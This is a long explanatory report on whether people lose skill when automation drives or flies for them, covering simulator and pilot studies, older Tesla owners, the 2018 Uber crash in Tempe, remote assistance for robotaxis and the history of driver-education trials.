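In simulators, people who have just taken over from automation often respond later and manoeuvre more violently than people who have been driving all along. Some experiments found that a longer automated drive made this worse. In *Automation Aftereffects*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022) tested whether the same happens in a real car. Seventeen Volvo employees followed another vehicle around a test track. While they played a game on a tablet, a driver in the back seat with his own steering wheel stood in for the automation. After 4.5 or 14 minutes, the car signalled them to take over, about 9 to 11 seconds before they reached a set of cones laid out like roadworks.

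Every driver switched the automation off well before the cones, and nobody crashed. They began to steer at about the same point as in manual driving, or earlier, even after the longer automated drive. They drove slightly faster and accelerated a little harder. But they had driven through the cones twice by hand beforehand, so practice may have hidden some clumsiness, and growing familiarity could explain the extra speed. The task was also easier than most simulator tests, in which drivers typically come upon a broken-down vehicle while travelling at more than 100 km/h.

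Pipkorn and colleagues also cite an experiment on public roads in which all the drivers were driving steadily within five seconds of taking over. They faced no hazard after those takeovers. At 110 km/h a car covers about 150 metres in five seconds. Unsteady driving over that distance is harmless on an empty road but could matter a great deal after a failure.

*Under pressure*, a simulator study of failures with and without a warning from the car, found that steering was less steady after drivers took over than while the automation was steering. This may only show that people steer less smoothly than a machine.

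### What pilots forget

Aviation has the longest record of research on this question because regulators had to decide how long a pilot may go without flying. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, doing mental calculations and picturing where the aircraft was.

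*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) examines whether the same split appears in pilots who fly regularly but leave much of the work to automation. Sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of 17,844 flying hours, spent about five hours in a simulator. They flew with the autopilot, then by hand while following a display that showed them how to steer, and then by hand from the basic instruments alone. Only two said they ever practised the last of these.

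The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well. On arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed 8% of the time with the autopilot and 15% to 23% of the time by hand, though the difference could be due to chance. They had more trouble when abandoning a landing and climbing away. They missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two manual conditions and 2 of 32 in the other.

The pilots did worse on the thinking tasks. The researchers took away the computer that normally handles navigation and had them use radio beacons and charts, which none of them had practised recently. The pilots remembered how to work the equipment but lost track of what came next. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune the beacon, but only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the approach, three descended below the minimum altitude, and four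 failed to begin a descent they had read from the chart and said aloud.

Casner and colleagues also disabled the warning system and introduced instrument faults. Almost every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but about a third did not check the other altimeters or heading indicators. With a faulty altimeter, 12 of the 16 left their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings were wrong, 15 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and eight set it off at least four times.

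About every two minutes, except during the faults, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Their minds wandered 20% of the time with the autopilot on and 7% when they flew from the basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, but with only 16 pilots, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.8. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their thinking skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing, but pilots who were weaker at navigation to begin with may have been more inclined to daydream.

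Nobody had tested these pilots before their years with automation, so the experiment shows which of their skills were weak but not how much those skills had declined. Hansman, an outside expert, told Inside Science that 16 pilots was a reasonable number for such an expensive experiment.

Manual flying skills may also be less durable than Casner's results suggest. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), in *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots*, had 57 Airbus pilots fly an approach and landing using basic instruments. Pilots with different levels of practice and training performed significantly differently, but practice and training varied together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

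The 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 is often cited as an example of fading skill, including in *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*. The automation handed control to the crew after detecting faulty airspeed readings, and the aircraft stalled. But the accident report, as quoted in that paper, lists among the causes "the absence of any training, at high altitude, in manual aeroplane handling", so the crash may be a better example of people never acquiring a skill than of people losing one.

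### From the cockpit to the car

Steering and braking resemble hand-flying. Tracking traffic, anticipating hazards and noticing the car's errors are closer to the tasks that the 747 pilots did badly. If drivers follow the same pattern, heavy users of automation will still steer competently but will be slower to see what is about to go wrong. They might not realise this, because the car would feel normal as soon as they took the wheel.

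Skill loss could be worse or milder in drivers than in pilots. Airlines check their pilots regularly, whereas many drivers never take another test. But drivers can drive by hand on any trip, and they can practise anticipating hazards whenever they watch the road, even with the automation on. The pilots had no such everyday practice with radio beacons.

In *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, several Tesla users described discomfort when driving manually. One borrowed an ordinary car for a road trip and was too scared to look away from the road. Another said that taking over now made him uneasy, though he used to be comfortable driving on his own. These accounts show reduced confidence, but not necessarily reduced skill. A driver who is afraid to look away from the road may be safer than one who isn't. A third user felt out of control in a conventional car, mainly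 because it did not slow itself on hills as his electric car did, which is unrelated to automation.

SECAN-Lab's *Driver Questionniares* lists open questions, including which driving skills disappear and how long that takes. SECAN-Lab planned to compare experienced drivers with people returning to driving after a long break. That would help show the effects of disuse, but people who stop driving no longer watch traffic from the driver's seat, as Level 2 users still do. To measure skill loss properly, researchers would have to test people's manual driving before they got an automated car and again a year or two later, and do the same with similar drivers who didn't get one. None of these studies did this, and neither did the six-month study of cruise control by Carney and colleagues, who tested driving only at the end.

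### Does driving more help?

In *Highly automated driving*, Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025) looked for personal characteristics that predict a successful takeover. The 113 drivers they analysed, aged 20 to 60, read a text on a side screen while riding in a simulated Level 3 car at 110 km/h. After about six minutes, the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary one. The driver had eight seconds to stop or change lanes, with two faster cars approaching in the next lane.

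Sixty-three drivers avoided a collision and 50 crashed. Most of those who crashed hit the first of the faster cars, which had been visible in the mirror until three seconds after the request. This looks more like a failure to take in the traffic than a failure to steer. However, the researchers excluded five people for technical problems or improper manoeuvres such as losing control, so the study provides little evidence about clumsy steering.

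They then tried to predict success from 15 measures, including tests of memory, attention and coordination. Three were biographical: age, years since getting a licence, and annual distance driven. Of these, only annual distance made it into the final model, and it mattered less than spatial memory or hand-eye coordination. An extra 17,600 km a year multiplied the odds of success by about 1.25. For a driver with the sample's average 56% chance of success, that would mean about 61%.

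This modestly supports the idea that recent practice matters more than long experience. Annual distance did not distinguish the two groups by itself, and the researchers picked their model from 32,767 combinations of the same measures, which makes it easy to find one that fits by luck. They checked the model against chance by shuffling the five measures they had already picked, without repeating the search. People who drive a lot may also be better drivers for other reasons. Above all, annual distance counts kilometres travelled, and an owner whose car does most of the driving can cover many kilometres with little practice.

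### Drivers who rarely drive by hand

The number of such owners is unknown. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) takes its figure from one man, Rohullah Hashimi, a full-time Uber driver in San Francisco, who told the San Francisco Chronicle that he relied on the system about 95% of the time. His estimate of his own use doesn't show how much the typical subscriber uses the system.

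The share of driving that is automated is a poor guide to how much practice someone gets, because people travel different distances. If an owner travels 10,000 miles a year and the car drives 95% of them, he drives 500 miles (about 800 km) by hand, well under the 2,000 km a year that Schnebelen and colleagues required of their volunteers. A professional who travels 40,000 miles a year with the same share of automation drives 2,000 miles by hand, more than some people who have no automation.

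The kind of driving the owner still does by hand also matters. If he takes over only to park, he gets little practice that would help in an emergency, but taking over at difficult junctions may give him better practice than a commuter gets from driving by hand on an empty motorway.

Hashimi also said that Uber's score for his driving, which reflects things like braking and acceleration, had risen from 70% to 98%. Passengers may well have a smoother ride, but the car does most of the driving, so the score can't show whether Hashimi's own driving has improved or declined.

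### Older drivers who rely on the car

Some older owners' driving skills have already declined for reasons unrelated to automation. *Seniors embrace Tesla automated driving technology despite questions about safety* (2026), an NPR report carried by Texas Public Radio, describes Joan Spalding, an 89-year-old in Colorado. She said that she had a serious crash while turning left two years earlier and realised her abilities were not what she wanted them to be. Her son suggested a Tesla. It now takes her along the mountain road to the house where she has lived for more than 50 years, and she said she would have to move without it.

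This is a large benefit, and critics who mention only the risk leave out what people like her would lose. *Forget rideshare. How seniors are using Teslas for transportation* (Payne, 2026) presents the system as an extra set of eyes for drivers whose eyesight and reflexes are declining. That describes an older person who can still drive and wants help, not someone who can no longer drive safely without the system. Tesla's marketing has blurred the difference. *Elderly People Who Can’t Drive Safely Anymore Are Buying Teslas* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company endorsed a video of a 71-year-old man who said his eyes were getting bad and he would otherwise have to rely on someone else to drive him.

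Nobody outside Tesla knows how common this is. PYMNTS's *Tesla Wants to Hand Seniors Their Car Keys Back* gives 1.74 million active subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026, up 67% in a year, and about 36 million licensed American drivers aged 70 and over, but not how many people are in both groups. BGR's *Tesla's FSD Feature May Be Popular With Seniors* found no official count either. Johnathon Ehsani of Johns Hopkins University summed up the research on how people use these cars as "We know nothing," in a Fast Company quote that Landymore repeats.

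Tesla claims that its system is up to nine times safer than human driving. Bryan Reimer, who studies drivers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told NPR that the company releases too little data for anyone to verify this. Even if the figure were right, it would not show how safe the system is for older drivers, because it covers both the system and the people supervising it, many of whom can presumably take over quickly. Alexandra Mueller of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety worries that drivers with age-related impairments won't be able to take over quickly.

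Data exist on older people's crashes, but not on their crashes with automation. Osmonbekov cites a University of Iowa study in which drivers aged 75 to 84 were more likely than those aged 45 to 64 to be at fault in crashes involving right turns or traffic signals. A car that handles signals well could prevent some of these crashes. But American regulators are investigating Tesla's system for running red lights, so it may sometimes fail in the situations where an older supervisor is least likely to catch the mistake.

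A simple comparison shows what one would need to know. Let *c* be the rate at which a person crashes when driving by hand, *f* the rate at which the automation needs rescuing, and *m* the share of rescues the person misses. The automation makes that person safer if

*f* × *m* < *c*.

Suppose an older driver would crash once every 50,000 miles by hand. If the automated car would crash once every 10,000 miles unless he intervened, he is safer using it as long as he prevents more than four in five of those crashes. If it would crash every 1,000 miles, he must prevent more than 49 in 50. If it would crash less than once every 50,000 miles, he is safer even if he never prevents one. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats all crashes as equally severe, but it shows how Spalding and Mueller could both be right, about different drivers or different versions of the software.

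The comparison also assumes that the person would otherwise drive. If he would have stopped driving, every crash with the automation is an extra crash, and the benefit to weigh against it is his mobility. Larry Dimmock, a 98-year-old Tesla owner, told NPR that he now makes trips he probably wouldn't have made before.

Age alone is a poor way to decide who can supervise, because the concern is impairment, which some people have at 65 and others don't have at 90. Schnebelen and colleagues report that in two large reviews, age explained only a small part of the variation in takeovers. But their own oldest participants were 60, and probably few people who have stopped trusting their reflexes volunteer for simulator studies.

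### Learning to drive with the automation on

New drivers have not yet built up the skill that automation might erode. Newly licensed drivers interviewed for *Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of driving?* felt that even their basic control of the car, such as steering and changing gear, was still improving substantially after the test, becoming smoother and taking less attention. The researchers knew of no study that had measured these skills through training and the first months of driving alone, so the drivers' impressions are the best available evidence.

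If those impressions are right, a novice who switches on lane centering in the first week gives up practice when it is most useful. Casner and colleagues found that hand skills last in pilots who had once mastered them, but they similarly warn that this may not hold if training puts less emphasis on those skills. Bainbridge feared for the next generation of operators for the same reason.

Experiments on takeovers offer some indirect support. Schnebelen and colleagues cite several in which experienced drivers took over better than novices, though no faster. But the novices' inexperience could explain this even if automation does no harm. To isolate any harm from automation, researchers would have to compare new drivers who use it with new drivers who don't, and test both groups on manual driving.

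Automation might also help novices. Crashes are most frequent in the first months of driving, and a car that stays in its lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead could prevent some of them while the driver learns. Nobody has shown whether this benefit outweighs the lost practice.

### Ways to keep the skill

Regular manual driving is the obvious remedy. Similarly, the International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, recommends that pilots practise flying by hand, because continuous use of automation does not strengthen that skill and could weaken it. The evidence that practice helps is reasonable for people who have stopped practising altogether and weaker for those who still practise a little. Among the 16 Boeing 747 pilots, those who practised hand-flying more did not perform significantly better on arrival or approach, but the sample was too small to rule out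 a benefit.

What people practise seems to matter. Casner and colleagues think that flying by hand while a display shows where to steer probably doesn't keep instrument-scanning skills sharp. For a driver, the equivalent might be steering while cruise control manages the gap to the car ahead. Practice would be more useful if the driver did everything, in traffic that requires some planning. Nobody has tested how often drivers need this, so any schedule, such as one trip in five, is a guess. Such a schedule would also be bad advice for someone who can no longer drive safely without automation and needs an assessment before practising.

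Periodic checks have a longer history in aviation. Casner and colleagues describe American rules that let a pilot fly alone in good visibility after almost two years without flying, but allow a gap of only six months for flying on instruments. This difference matches the evidence on which skills fade faster. Yet pilots who had practised puzzling instrument readings in their airlines' refresher training handled the faults no better than those who had not. Casner and colleagues suspect that the training covers only a few familiar failures. A driving check that always used the same hazard would have the same weakness.

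A desk-based test is not yet accurate enough for licensing either. The best model that Schnebelen and colleagues found predicted success for 20 of the 50 drivers who crashed and failure for 13 of the 63 who did not. A licensing authority that relied on it would pass two in five of the drivers who would crash. The Dutch institute SWOV says that fitness to drive still matters in partly automated cars, but notes that opinions differ on whether formal training and tests should change.

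Casner and colleagues also suggest that operators keep their thinking skills by actively following what the automation does, which would take a driver no extra time. This suggestion fits their finding on wandering minds, but they doubt whether people can keep following a system that seldom fails. They cite better evidence for computer-based simulators, which can safely present many different failures. An earlier takeover request may do more than any training to reduce the brief clumsiness after a takeover. The drivers on Pipkorn's test track had several seconds at the wheel before they had to steer between the cones, and they managed well.

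## How do people who supervise vehicles for a living learn the job?

A company that pays people to supervise automated vehicles can select, train and retest them, as airlines do with pilots, and can also limit their hours and film them at work. A private driver of a Level 2 car usually needs only a licence and can supervise for ten hours after a bad night's sleep. Paid supervisors therefore show how much training and management can achieve, and the best-documented case of paid supervision is a failure.

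### The test operator's job

In early 2018, Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which was developing a driverless car, had 254 operators and 16 supervisors in Tempe, Arizona, for 40 test vehicles. After one of the vehicles killed a pedestrian that March, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, described how Uber had chosen and trained these operators.

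Applicants had to be at least 21, with few traffic violations and one to three years' driving experience, depending on their age. Training took at least three weeks. In the first week, trainees spent three days in a classroom and two getting used to the vehicle. In the second, they drove on a closed course where motorised dummies stood in for pedestrians, including jaywalkers. They also learned what the automation could not do, and had to pass a written test and a driving test. In the third, a mentor rode with them on public roads and decided whether they were ready.

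The job itself went roughly like this:

1. The operator inspected the vehicle and its automation, drove out by hand and switched the automation on.
2. On the road, she watched both the traffic and the automation, with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake.
3. When something unusual happened, such as an odd manoeuvre, she recorded it on a tablet with one or two touches.
4. If a crash threatened, she took control. The tablet then showed two icons for ten seconds, so that she could mark the takeover as hazardous or merely odd.
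5. She pulled over or finished the route before reporting the takeover to her supervisor.

Uber expected operators to intervene in an emergency only if a collision was imminent, not because the software had misclassified something. This gave operators a reason to delay, though a supervisor seldom has time to wait.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a 44-year-old operator was on a test route she had already completed 73 times with the automation on. She had passed the training, attended refresher classes and earned a performance award a few months before, and nobody had ever reprimanded her. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put it. On her first lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight, without incident, on the stretch of road where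 the crash later happened.

The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its sensors detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before impact. Uber's software made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle at different times, and discarded the record of her movement each time the classification changed. As a result, it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the system to hold back the brakes for the next second, in case of a false alarm, without alerting the operator. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

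The failure produced no alert while one could still have helped. About 19 minutes earlier, the same operator had handled another failure without difficulty. That time, the system warned her that it was disengaging, and she took over three seconds later.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend before the crash site. That estimate looks cautious, because the car was about 74 metres from the crash site when it left the bend and needed about 21 metres to stop. That left 53 metres, or 2.7 seconds at the car's speed, to start braking.

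Uber had made two changes that left the operator as almost the only safeguard. Until the autumn of 2017, each vehicle carried a second person, who recorded events on a laptop and monitored the car's path. Uber then introduced the tablet and gave both jobs to one operator, which allowed it to run more vehicles. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as Cruise, used two people. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's automation was on, partly because the two radar systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

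If two people each missed one hazard in ten, independently, both would miss the same hazard only one time in a hundred. A real pair would have done worse, because one of them had a laptop to look at and both could get bored on the same road. But having a colleague next to her might also have discouraged the operator from watching television.

### Who was to blame

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risk inadequately, overseeing its operators ineffectively and lacking measures against automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less closely when it rarely fails. It attributed all three failures to Uber's inadequate safety culture. It also found that the pedestrian contributed by crossing outside a crosswalk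 while impaired by drugs, and that the Arizona Department of Transportation contributed by not overseeing the testing sufficiently.

The NTSB ruled out the operator's licence, experience and knowledge of the automation as factors in the crash, along with fatigue and drug use on her part, so teaching her more about the system probably would not have prevented it. She had trained for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

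Better oversight might have helped prevent the Tempe crash. Every Uber test car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and usually only after somebody had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed the Tempe operator's videos before the crash. Reviewing ten minutes of video per operator each week would have taken about 42 hours, or less than three hours for each supervisor. Almost any ten minutes of video from the drive on the night of the crash would have shown the operator looking down.

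Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph, after changing the software and the way it managed operators.

| | Private driver of a Level 2 car | Uber operator, March 2018 | Uber operator, December 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Usually none | Three weeks, with written and driving tests | Three weeks, including 30 hours before operating a vehicle, with tests and yearly recertification |
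| Time limit | None | 10 hours' driving, with a break after at most 4.5 | 4 hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after 2 |
| Check on attention | Reminders from the car | Video that supervisors rarely watched | A chime after several seconds of looking away, and a report to the supervisor |
| Second person | Not required | No | Yes |

The operator's car in March 2018 did not alert her when she looked away, as many privately owned cars now do. The training hardly grew longer after the crash. Most of the changes were based on the assumption that trained people would still lose attention. The NTSB said only that the second operator and the new camera "begin" to address the weaknesses in oversight.

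### What the industry wrote down

A year and a half after the crash, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry programme linked to SAE International, published voluntary guidance on choosing and training test drivers. The guidance covers selection, basic driver training, training on the automation, first drives on public roads, and periodic re-evaluation (AVSC, 2019). The consortium suggested a minimum of three years' driving experience, according to FenderBender's *Safety Group Notes Need for Human Oversight with AVs* (2019), while Uber had accepted some applicants with one year.

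The following year, SAE International (2020) added this guidance to J3018, its document on testing prototypes on public roads, and upgraded the document from an information report to a recommended practice. The British equivalent, PAS 1884, recommends skills tests and refresher training, according to a page from BSI, the British national standards body (*PAS 1884*, 2021). It assigns duties to both the operator and the organisation running the trial. BSI's *Safety operators in automated vehicle testing and trialling* (2021) covers only operators who are in the vehicle or can see it directly, which excludes someone watching through cameras from another city.

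These documents mostly describe what Uber already had on paper in 2018, when it selected, trained and tested its operators. Oversight and re-evaluation are the parts that might have made a difference in Tempe, but they work only if a company carries them out every week. Some companies have paid outsiders to check their practices. AVSC announced in December 2021 that the certification body TÜV SÜD had audited how Argo AI, a developer of driverless cars, selected, trained and oversaw its test drivers. Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, already had a fatigue management programme for its vehicle operators, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). Before the crash, Uber's only communication with operators about fatigue had been one memo to their supervisors.

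### Answering a vehicle's question

When a company removes the operator from the car, remote staff take over some of the job. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies about their remote staff. Interiano (2026) compared the staff who help Aurora's driverless lorries with the dispatchers who advise human drivers in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. Aurora's remote staff can suggest how to deal with an unusual road closure, for example, but they cannot steer or brake.

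Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, said in his reply that software assigns each vehicle's request to a free agent certified for that kind of request. He said the agent usually answers within seconds, while the vehicle keeps driving itself and often resolves the problem before the answer arrives. The agent then returns to the pool and may next help a different vehicle.

Remote driving is a different job, because a person controls the vehicle's movement directly. Karen Steakley of Tesla wrote that its remote staff may do this as a last resort, for instance to move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to arrive. She said they may take over at 2 mph or less and drive at up to 10 mph. Waymo says it has no remote drivers, but a specially trained agent can prompt a stopped vehicle to creep forward at 2 mph to get off a fast road. As of February 2026, nobody had used this function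 outside training. This is a good example of Bainbridge's problem, because an agent who needs the skill will have practised it only in exercises.

Delay matters much more for driving than for advice. If the picture takes *d*₁ seconds to reach the operator, the operator takes *r* seconds to react, and the command takes *d*₂ seconds to return, a vehicle moving at speed *v* travels

*v* × (*d*₁ + *r* + *d*₂)

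before it responds. Motional, another robotaxi developer, reported delays of 0.3 seconds from vehicle to agent and 0.08 seconds back. With those delays and a one-second reaction, a car would travel about 6 metres at 10 mph and 28 metres at 45 mph. Motional's agents only give advice, but the figures show why a company that allows remote driving would restrict it to walking or jogging pace.

When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, it also had an employee ride in the front passenger seat as a safety monitor. The monitor had to watch the road much as a test operator does, but had no steering wheel or pedals, so even one who saw a danger in time had fewer ways to avoid it. Steakley's letter describes how Tesla trains its remote staff, whom the senator had asked about, but not how it trains these monitors.

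### The skills a remote assistant needs

A remote assistant joins a journey partway through and has to work out from camera images which vehicles are parked, which are waiting and what a police officer's gesture means. Waymo screens applicants for colour blindness and tests their spatial recognition. It trains assistants with replays of real events, followed by supervised work on live requests. They need a separate certificate for each type of request, which also makes it easier to switch between vehicles because they handle only the kinds of problem they have trained for.

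Answering quickly can make agents less accurate. Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time, and Motional measures its agents on successful completion and the time taken to connect and resolve a request. An agent under pressure to answer may respond before understanding the scene, as can happen with drivers who take over too quickly. Some systems present a plan for the agent to approve, which is quicker than devising one, but people may accept a plausible suggestion too readily.

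The letters and the companies' later answers, published in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), show how much practices vary between companies.

| Company | Training | Working day | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Certificate for each type of request; recertification every six months | Shifts of about 9 hours; agents can log out for a break | 0.15 s in the US, 0.25 s from abroad |
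| Tesla | Classroom and behind-the-wheel training, simulated cases, assessment by a team lead | 7.5 hours of active work, two 15-minute breaks and lunch | Not disclosed |
| Aurora | Courses, shadowing, assisted practice, skill assessments | 12-hour shifts, three or four days a week | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Multi-day course, simulations, supervised work with live vehicles | A 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, and lunch | 0.10–0.14 s; at worst 0.5 s |
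| Motional | About 60 days, including closed-course practice | Not stated | 0.3 s to the agent, 0.08 s back |

Markey's office considers the longer delay for Waymo's agents abroad a safety risk. It would be one for remote driving, but an extra tenth of a second makes little difference when an agent takes several seconds to answer. The traffic may change far more during those seconds than during the extra delay. Waymo and Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, say their vehicles would reject advice that had become unsafe by the time it arrived.

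That safeguard does not catch every wrong answer. A vehicle can check whether a suggested path would hit something it has identified, but if it requested help because it could not interpret what its sensors picked up, it has no good way of detecting that the answer is wrong. Markey's office cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The office asks whether the assistant held an American licence and whether delay played a part, but presents no evidence on either question. A simple mistake about what the camera showed could have had the same result.

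### What the law requires of them

Arizona did not require Uber's operators to hold a commercial licence, and the operator in Tempe held an ordinary car licence. In 2018 the state also had no process for approving a company's plan to keep its operators attentive. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require such a plan, and have experts evaluate it, before granting a testing permit.

The United States has no federal standard for remote staff, according to Markey's office, although a company may have to accept conditions to get a particular permission. Christopher Nalevanko, Zoox's general counsel, wrote that the company's federal exemption allows remote guidance and includes training and reporting requirements. California has training rules for remote operators, which Zoox says it meets. James Owens of Nuro, another developer, wrote that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles reviews Nuro's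 California-based assistants and adds them to its permits.

Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires a driverless vehicle to have a technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate the automation during operation and approve manoeuvres from outside the vehicle. The role resembles that of an American remote assistant, but American companies have largely designed that job themselves.

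A driving licence is the most common requirement. About half of Waymo's remote agents work in the Philippines and must hold a licence valid there, and Waymo trains them in American road rules. The other six companies require an American licence, though Motional makes an exception for a few people who can't get one because of a physical disability. The exception is reasonable, because someone who can't operate a pedal may still read a traffic scene well. An American licence shows that an agent once learned the local rules, but not that the agent can judge a junction from eight camera images in a few seconds. Senator Edward J. Markey's office has announced a bill that would set standards for where remote operators work, what qualifications they need and how much delay is allowed.

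The industry's voluntary guidance on training remote assistants is newer than its guidance for test drivers. The AVSC included some training guidance in a 2023 document on remote assistance, according to Interiano. On 25 August 2026 it added a document on training, qualification, assessment and human factors (AVSC, 2026).

### Does training solve the attention problem?

People are bad at sustained vigilance, and training alone did not solve that problem in Tempe. Remote assistance reduces it by changing the job. Waymo's agents do not watch a vehicle and wait for it to fail, so they have much less need for sustained vigilance. They also get more practice than private owners. A situation that one car encounters once a year will come up several times a day in a fleet of 3,000, so a pool of agents can become good at handling it.

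The drawback is that the agents normally hear only about problems the vehicle detects. In Tempe, the software sent no request for help with the pedestrian while there was still time to act. A remote assistant waiting for a request would have been as little help as the distracted operator, but an attentive operator in the driver's seat could probably have prevented the crash. A company that relies on remote assistance therefore needs automation that rarely fails without requesting help, because nobody is watching for such failures.

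We don't know how heavily the vehicles rely on remote staff, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often those staff intervene. Waymo (2026) reports that in February about 70 agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, which drove over four million miles a week. If every request took 30 seconds and the agents never rested, they could answer about 1.4 million a week, or one for every three miles driven. The true rate must be lower, since agents have breaks and other duties, but it could be one request every 10 miles or one every 1,000.

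The companies have published even less about how well their staff do the job. McNamara reports that Waymo's vehicles had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas over 127 million miles. That figure covers the whole system and doesn't measure how often agents gave wrong answers that did no harm. Motional says that remote assistance has never caused or contributed to a crash or near miss involving its vehicles. TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance in 2025, including several days at one of its centres, and confirmed that the programme followed the industry's guidance. Such an audit can establish that agents receive the training, but not how much it improves their answers.

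Companies could measure this with records they already keep. Waymo logs every interaction, so it could publish the share of wrong answers by type of request and by hour of the shift. A company with cameras like those Uber installed after the crash could count how often operators look away in their first and fourth hours at the wheel, and in their first and twelfth months. None of the seven letters to the senator includes such figures.

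## What does the history of teaching people to drive show?

Ordinary driving is the best-documented case of a society teaching almost everyone a dangerous new skill. Over about a century, governments and schools tried lessons, tests, advanced courses and staged licences. Researchers then counted the crashes, which nobody has yet done for training people to supervise automated vehicles. Judged by those counts, lessons have worked less well than most parents would expect.

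### From chauffeurs to school courses

The first motorists learned mostly from one another and from the maker or dealer who sold them the car and showed them the controls. Motoring clubs passed on advice, and wealthy owners hired chauffeurs, who were often mechanics too. Controls differed between makes. Ford's Model T, on sale from 1908, had pedals for the gears on the left, reverse in the middle and the brake on the right, with a throttle lever at the steering wheel. Someone who had learned on it had to relearn much of how to drive in most other cars.

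Governments often licensed drivers long before testing them. British drivers had to buy a licence from 1904, but new drivers did not have to pass a test until 1935.

Williams, Preusser and Ledingham (2009), in *Feasibility Study on Evaluating Driver Education Curriculum*, trace the first known driver education programmes in American high schools to the 1910s and formal courses to the 1930s. A national conference in 1949 settled on 30 hours in the classroom and six at the wheel. Enrolment rose from about 200,000 students in 1947 to 1.3 million in 1967.

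Early research seemed to justify this growth. By the early 1960s, a reviewer had collected 30 studies that linked the courses to fewer crashes, but many compared teenagers who had chosen to take a course with teenagers who hadn't. According to IIHS, McGuire and Kersh showed in 1969 that this comparison was flawed because graduates of the courses were more likely to be female, came from richer families and later drove fewer miles. Even if the courses had taught these drivers nothing, an insurer could profitably offer them a discount, as Allstate had done since 1952.

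### The DeKalb County experiment

In the late 1970s, researchers at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration listed more than 1,700 things a driver does, had safety experts rate how critical each one was, and built a course around the most critical ones. They tested the course on 16,338 high-school students in DeKalb County, Georgia, at a cost of more than $4 million.

All the students had said they wanted a licence as soon as possible. The researchers grouped them within each school by sex, grades and family background, then randomly assigned the members of each group to one of three conditions.

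| Condition | Students | Teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Performance Curriculum | 5,464 | More than 70 hours in the classroom, in a simulator, on a closed course and on the road, some of it at night |
| Pre-driver licensing course | 5,430 | About 20 hours on the skills needed for the licence test, and one hour on the road |
| Control | 5,444 | No school course |

The same specially recruited instructors taught both courses. Even the long course included only 3.3 hours on public roads.

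The crash results are clearest in *School-based driver education for the prevention of traffic crashes* (Roberts and Kwan, 2001), a review of randomised trials for the health-research network Cochrane. The review combines the two taught groups and covers two to four years of follow-up for everyone. The last row of the table is the third row divided by the second.

| | Taught | Control |
|---|---|---|
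| Students | 10,894 | 5,444 |
| Obtained a licence | 87.3% | 84.3% |
| Crashed at least once as a driver | 27.5% | 26.7% |
| Crashed, as a share of those with a licence | 31.5% | 31.7% |

The small excess of crashes among taught students could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% fewer students crashing to 9% more, so any benefit over the whole period was probably tiny.

### The dispute over the reanalyses

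In the original report, *Evaluation of safe performance secondary school driver education curriculum demonstration project*, Stock, Weaver and colleagues (1983) were more favourable. They found that students from both courses had significantly fewer accidents and violations in their first six months of licensed driving. Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2025), in *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training*, report a 13.1% reduction in crashes over those months, which they attribute to the most rigorous reanalysis of the data. Williams and colleagues, however, say that the most sophisticated analyses found the courses harmful. Allan Williams had co-written one of those analyses, so he is not a neutral judge.

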